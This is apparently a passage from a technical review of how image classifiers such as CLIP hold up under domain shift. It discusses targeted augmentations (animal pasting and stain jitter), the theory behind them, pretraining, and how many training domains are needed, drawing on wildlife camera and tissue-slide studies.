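If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketched violin has a similarity of 0.6, every web picture with a higher similarity to the sketch is removed, including all copies of it. The web collection is then no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, so near copies can't be the main source of CLIP's robustness.

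The deletion can leave sketches in the training set. A sketch of a cat stays if it is less similar to the sketched violin than a violin photograph is, so the new models could still learn what sketches look like. Deleting more of the similar pictures had a larger effect. Deleting the 50 to 150 million pictures most similar to a test lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar, half of the original collection, did not lower accuracy. This is a reason for developers to choose extra training images that resemble those the model will see in deployment, even if CLIP doesn't depend on exact matches.

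### Recent models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 image classifiers, the broadest recent survey of this kind. For robustness to new domains, they divide a model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and combine five test sets. A score of 0.5 means that a model is half as accurate on shifted images. Three of the sets contain edited pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes, so the score isn't purely about natural shifts. Each row of the table compares groups of similar networks:

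| Change in training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers: larger ImageNet collection instead of the standard one | 81% → 84% | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Convolutional networks: the same change | 82% → 84% | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Pretraining without labels, then full training on ImageNet | 81% → 84% | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Vision-language training, as in CLIP | 81% → 74% | 0.56 → 1.00 |

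Vision-language models did as well on the shifted images as on ordinary ones. Easier tests may explain part of this, since ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Hesse and colleagues accept that the training data also contain styles found in the tests, but add that these models beat others with similarly large training sets. That advantage may also come from skipping the final training on ImageNet that the other models receive. Fang and colleagues cite work in which effective robustness shrank steadily during such training. A developer who trains a robust general model further on a narrow set of shelf photographs may lose some of that robustness.

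In the survey, three popular training recipes that combine strong augmentation with a different loss and longer schedules also lowered the score from 0.52 to about 0.3, and the score on computed corruptions from 0.50 to between 0.04 and 0.06. At that level, a network that is right on 80% of clean photographs would be right on about 5% of corrupted ones. This is hard to believe, because RandAugment slightly reduced the error on corrupted ImageNet in Yoo and Yoon's tests. A mismatch in how the images were prepared for the tests could produce such figures, so they are weak evidence against augmentation.

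CLIP can be robust to natural shifts without being equally robust to corruptions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the ViT-B/16 model averaged 57.2% accuracy on four natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches) but only 25.5% on computer-generated corruptions. They also compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP while it is in use. Several of these make many altered copies of each incoming picture, keep the copies on which the model is most confident, and combine or tune the answers. The best method on natural shifts reached 63.0%, a gain of 5.8 points, but it also gained 3.6 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so only about 2.2 points reflect greater robustness to the shifts. It reached 27.4% on corruptions. The best method on corruptions reached 30.9% but gained almost nothing on natural shifts.

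CLIP's design dates from 2021, and these results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Large general models up to 2024 needed further training to handle specialised images. Jeon and colleagues asked several of them whether a tissue slide showed a tumour. CLIP was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and GPT-4o 58%. On the wildlife photographs, GPT-4o reached 52% and CLIP 14%, against 70% for a pretrained ViT further trained on such pictures. After further training on each dataset, the open model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 51% to 95% on tissue and from 5% to 91% on animals. InstructBLIP, another open model, reached 99.9% on tissue after the same training but only 12% on animals, so success on one kind of specialised image didn't guarantee success on another.

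## Augmentations designed for a known shift

RandAugment and similar methods treat tissue slides and wildlife photographs the same way, and their gains on new domains are small or uneven. A developer who knows how the domains differ can instead change only the features that mislead a model. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) call this targeted augmentation and work out when it should help in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*.

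### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort the features of an image by whether they help to predict the label and whether they vary between domains. In wildlife photographs, where each camera is a domain, the four kinds look like this:

| | Similar in every domain | Differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | the animal's body | the habitat, such as savanna or rainforest |
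| Doesn't help | the direction the animal faces | background details, such as two trees or three |

In wildlife camera images, the habitat helps identify the animal, because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala and the animal itself may be only a dark blur. The individual trees are spurious cues. If one camera photographs mostly zebras, a model can learn to associate the three trees in its view with zebras.

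Each type of augmentation changes different features in the table. A generic augmentation, such as a flip, changes the direction the animal faces but keeps the same trees. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between domains, including both the trees and the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat.

### Why more images from the same domains don't help

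To compare the three, Gao and colleagues use a linear model in which every feature is a number. The average value of each domain-dependent feature varies between domains with variance τ², and its value in a single image varies around that average with variance σ². The label depends on the object and on the domain's averages for the useful features. The model can't observe these averages directly.

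Suppose a model has two input features, one useful and one misleading, and the label equals the domain's average for the useful one. In the only training domain, both features have an average of 1 and a variance σ² of 0.1. They predict the label equally well there, so the model with the lowest squared error gives each a weight of 0.476 and predicts 0.95 on average, close to the correct 1. In a new domain where the useful feature averages 1 and the misleading one averages −1, the two cancel and the model predicts 0 on average instead of 1.

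More images from the first domain wouldn't help, because those weights are already the best for unlimited data from that domain. If augmentation randomises the misleading feature around zero, its weight falls to 0, the useful feature's weight becomes 0.91, and the model outputs 0.91 in both domains. If augmentation randomises both features, both weights fall to 0, leaving the model no feature to predict from.

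For D training domains and p domain-dependent features, with D smaller than p, Gao and colleagues prove that without targeting

average excess error ≥ E_max × (1 − D/p)

where E_max = τ²γ²B² / (1 + γ²)

The excess error is how much a model's squared error on new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear model. γ² is τ²/σ², and B² is the sum of the squared true weights of the useful features. E_max is the excess error of a model that ignores every domain-dependent feature. Full randomisation gives exactly this error, however many domains there are.

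The simulations use 5 useful features and 500 misleading ones, so p is 505. With 50 domains, the lower bound on excess error is 1 − 50/505, or about 90% of the maximum, whether each domain has a thousand images or a million. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound because it only adds variety that unlimited images would already contain. Lowering the bound to half of the maximum would take about 253 domains.

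With targeted augmentation, the model only has to learn about the 5 useful features. Gao and colleagues prove an upper bound on its excess error that shrinks roughly as log D / D, where D is the number of domains. With γ² = 10, as in the simulations, and 200 domains, the bound is about 6% of the maximum, while at least 60% remains without targeting. The bound doesn't apply to as few as 50 domains, but the exact error formula in the proof typically gives less than 1% in that case.

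These results depend on strong assumptions. The model is linear, each domain supplies unlimited images, and the augmentation randomises exactly the misleading features. The training domains are also assumed to be random draws from the same population as the new ones, which wouldn't hold for a developer who photographs one chain of shops and then sells the model abroad. Nobody can count the domain-dependent features of real photographs, so the 90% figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a real model's error.

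Generic augmentation helps when there are few training images. In a simulation with 100,000 images, it made no difference, but with 5,000 it lowered the error on new domains by stopping the model from memorising individual images. Targeted augmentation still did much better unless there were about 1,000 domains or more. With 5,000 images, full randomisation also beat generic augmentation when there were few domains, but fell behind as the number of domains grew.

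### Animals on new backgrounds

Gao and colleagues then tried the idea on the wildlife photographs that Koh and colleagues had assembled, with 243 training cameras and 182 categories. Their augmentation has three steps:

1. Cut out the animal along an outline that other software has drawn automatically.
2. Pick a random empty photograph from a training camera that also saw this species. More than a third of the training photographs are empty.
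3. Paste the animal onto it and keep the label.

They trained a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and averaged its scores over species:

| Augmentation | Cameras in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Pasting onto any empty background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Pasting onto cameras that saw the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |
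| Pasting within the same country | 49.3 | 36.7 |

Restricting pasting to cameras that had recorded the species added effective robustness, whereas RandAugment's gain was about what its score on familiar cameras would predict. As a check, the last row shows pasting within a country, which worked equally well. This suggests that choosing cameras by species does preserve the habitat, although the locations of about half the cameras were unknown.

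The theory only partly fits these results. The linear model predicts that pasting onto any background is the worst choice because it scrambles the habitat, but this produced 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained. Keeping the habitat added the other 1.8. The simulation with few images is probably the closer match, because many species are rare.

### Stain on tissue slides

Gao and colleagues also used the tumour slides from Koh and colleagues' collection, where each domain is a hospital. Laboratories stain the tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the resulting colour varies between hospitals. In the three training hospitals, colour happened to predict the label. Cell shapes also differ between hospitals, partly because one training hospital had many more patients with later-stage cancer, but a model should use them because they are evidence of a tumour.

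Stain colour jitter, which Gao and colleagues took from earlier medical work, changes the dye and leaves the cells alone. A dye absorbs light, so if a pixel lets through a share t of the light, the amount of dye is proportional to −ln t. The software converts each pixel into amounts of dye, multiplies them by a random number near 1, adds a random number near 0, and converts the result back into a colour. The table shows a simplified case with a single dye. The middle column gives the light that passes through with 10% more dye, and the last gives the effect of an ordinary brightness change that darkens the nucleus equally:

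| Part of the slide | Original | 10% more dye | Lower brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Pale tissue | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Dark nucleus | 50% | 47% | 47% |

Extra dye leaves clear glass clear, whereas the brightness change darkens the glass too, which no change in dye would do.

The network without augmentation correctly classified 65.2% of patches from a new hospital. RandAugment, the best of the other methods, reached 75.3%, and stain jitter reached 90.5%. CutMix scored 60.9%, worse than no augmentation, perhaps because pasting patches together mixes up the cells. These are averages over 20 training runs. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the jitter using labelled slides from another hospital, and a developer would need such slides too.

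A third test used recordings of bird calls, converted into images of their frequencies. Pasting calls onto background sound from the same region raised the score on new microphones from 27.8 to 37.8. Using background sound from any region raised it only to 33.7, so keeping the habitat accounted for a larger part of the gain than in the first two tests.

### Smaller gains on pretrained models

The gains shrank when Gao and colleagues started from a large CLIP model. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP beat the smaller networks that used it. Stain jitter raised CLIP's accuracy on the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, which still removed more than a quarter of its errors. Pasting animals raised its score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5.

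Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, tested whether pretraining and targeted augmentation can replace each other. They used smaller networks that had first learned from unlabelled images:

| Training | Animals, new cameras | Tissue, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Pretraining without labels | 31.2 | 91.4 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 |
| Both | 36.9 | 94.9 |

On tissue images, targeted augmentation or pretraining alone gave most of the gain, and combining them did better still. On wildlife photographs, pretraining hardly helped. Qu and Xie attribute this to differences between the two shifts, but the pretraining data also differed. The wildlife network was pretrained on ImageNet and the tissue network on unlabelled tissue images. Pretraining on unlabelled wildlife photographs might have worked better.

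Newer pathology models may have less left to gain. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports higher robustness scores for every model tested after the extra training, but balanced accuracy, averaged over three tissue datasets, stayed at 0.944 for Phikon-v2 and fell from 0.968 to 0.963 for UNI2-h. Making a model's internal representation less dependent on stain therefore doesn't always make its predictions more accurate.

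### Knowing what to change

Designing these augmentations requires knowing which features mislead the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *D-GAP* that stain jitter requires knowledge of staining chemistry, and that pasting animals into images requires outlines of the animals. In PlantVillage, the background paper, lighting and focus all carried information about the label, so a developer who thought only of the paper would have left the other two cues in place.

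The right target also depends on how the model will be used. According to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), ecologists mostly want a model that stays reliable at one fixed site over the years, as seasons and vegetation change. Randomising the location does not address that need. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes an increasingly common alternative, which is to detect the animal first and give the classifier only the cropped box. This takes less design work than pasting but discards most of the habitat.

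Even a developer who knows which feature will shift must choose how much to vary it. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, Hong (2026) found that weak stain jitter gave 80.4% accuracy on the new hospital and strong jitter gave 88.4%. Hong's method measures how much the stain varies in 1,000 training images, then searches within that range during training for the change that raises the loss most. This gave 93.9%, and the results varied less between runs. These accuracies are averaged over slides, so they aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

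Hong also guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, that a new hospital's stain will fall within the range. The calculation treats the 1,000 images as a random sample of what the model will meet, but they come from only three hospitals, so the guarantee applies to new images from those hospitals and gives little assurance about a fourth. The linear model exposes the same confusion of images with domains. The method also requires knowing in advance that stain is the problem. A similar search over general colour, contrast and sharpness changes scored 56.4%, below the 63.9% of plain training.

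Wang and colleagues try to do without the expert. Their method uses the description of an image as a sum of waves. It keeps the position of each wave, which preserves outlines, and moves its strength towards that in an image from the new domain:

new strength = (1 − w) × strength in the training image + w × strength in the new image

The weight w is larger for waves to which the network's loss is more sensitive. If the strengths are 10 and 4 and w is 0.7, the new strength is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The software then blends in some of the new image's pixels to restore detail.

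The method raised the score on new wildlife cameras from 31.2 to 36.8 and accuracy on the new hospital from 91.4% to 96.4%. It beat hand-designed augmentations on tissue but only matched them on animals, where Qu and Xie report 36.9, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it beats them. A simpler version, which mixes only the low frequencies by a fixed rule, reached 36.0 and 96.1%, so the sensitivity weights account for only a small part of the benefit. Most of it seems to come from the unlabelled images of the new domain, which replace the expert's knowledge. Developers can't use the method without getting such images in advance, and each training step took 3.7 times as long as in plain training.

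*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents an agent, based on a language model, that asks a developer where a medical model will be used, picks likely changes from a catalogue, tests the model on them and suggests augmentations. For a skin cancer classifier that would run on smartphone pictures, it picked lighting, zoom, compression and backgrounds. Retraining with the suggested augmentations recovered 15–25% of the performance lost under real shifts, more than AutoAugment did. At less than half a dollar, an audit is a cheap way to get a first list of likely changes, but the agent can only choose from those in the catalogue.

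Image generators could widen the range of augmentations. *PAPT++* (2026) describes a method for developers who have images from only one domain. During training, the classifier steers a generator towards images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Such a method can produce scenes that no fixed alteration could, but a generator that wasn't trained on images from a particular scanner or with a particular stain is unlikely to reproduce their effects correctly.

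### Collecting images from more domains

Developers can also collect images from more places, which saves them from having to work out which features mislead. With enough domains, the accidental link between three trees and zebras disappears. Dwork and Hu (2025) prove in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that any kind of model that can learn from random examples can also learn to do reasonably well across a family of domains, given enough of them. But developers must sample those domains at random, which is much harder than using whichever shops or hospitals agree to take part.

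A fixed budget then raises the question of how many images to take in each place. In a theoretical analysis, Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

images per domain ≥ a / (number of domains) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the accuracy wanted. If a is 10,000 and b is 100, ten domains need 1,100 images each, a hundred need 200, and a thousand need 110. The floor b never goes away. The formula is also slightly optimistic, because the derivation drops a positive term, and the full expression can require up to twice as many images.

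*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) tests the effect of the number of training domains with a pretrained ResNet-18 on PACS, OfficeHome and a collection of digits. Going from one training domain to two and three generally narrowed the gap between error on a new domain and training error. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the results fluctuated, and clip art in OfficeHome, where the number of domains mattered less. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower error on the new domain, since the gap also narrows if training error rises.

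Wildlife researchers still face both shortages. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on the further training of open models on British wildlife, describes a study of 47,279 photographs from Parks Canada. The study's best model was right on 95.6% of photographs at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones. Average recall, the share of an animal's photographs that the model identifies, was 97% for categories with more than 1,000 training photographs and 75% for those with fewer than 500, where it varied widely from one animal to the next. More cameras would help improve accuracy at new locations, but a camera in a new forest may photograph a rare animal only a few times a year.
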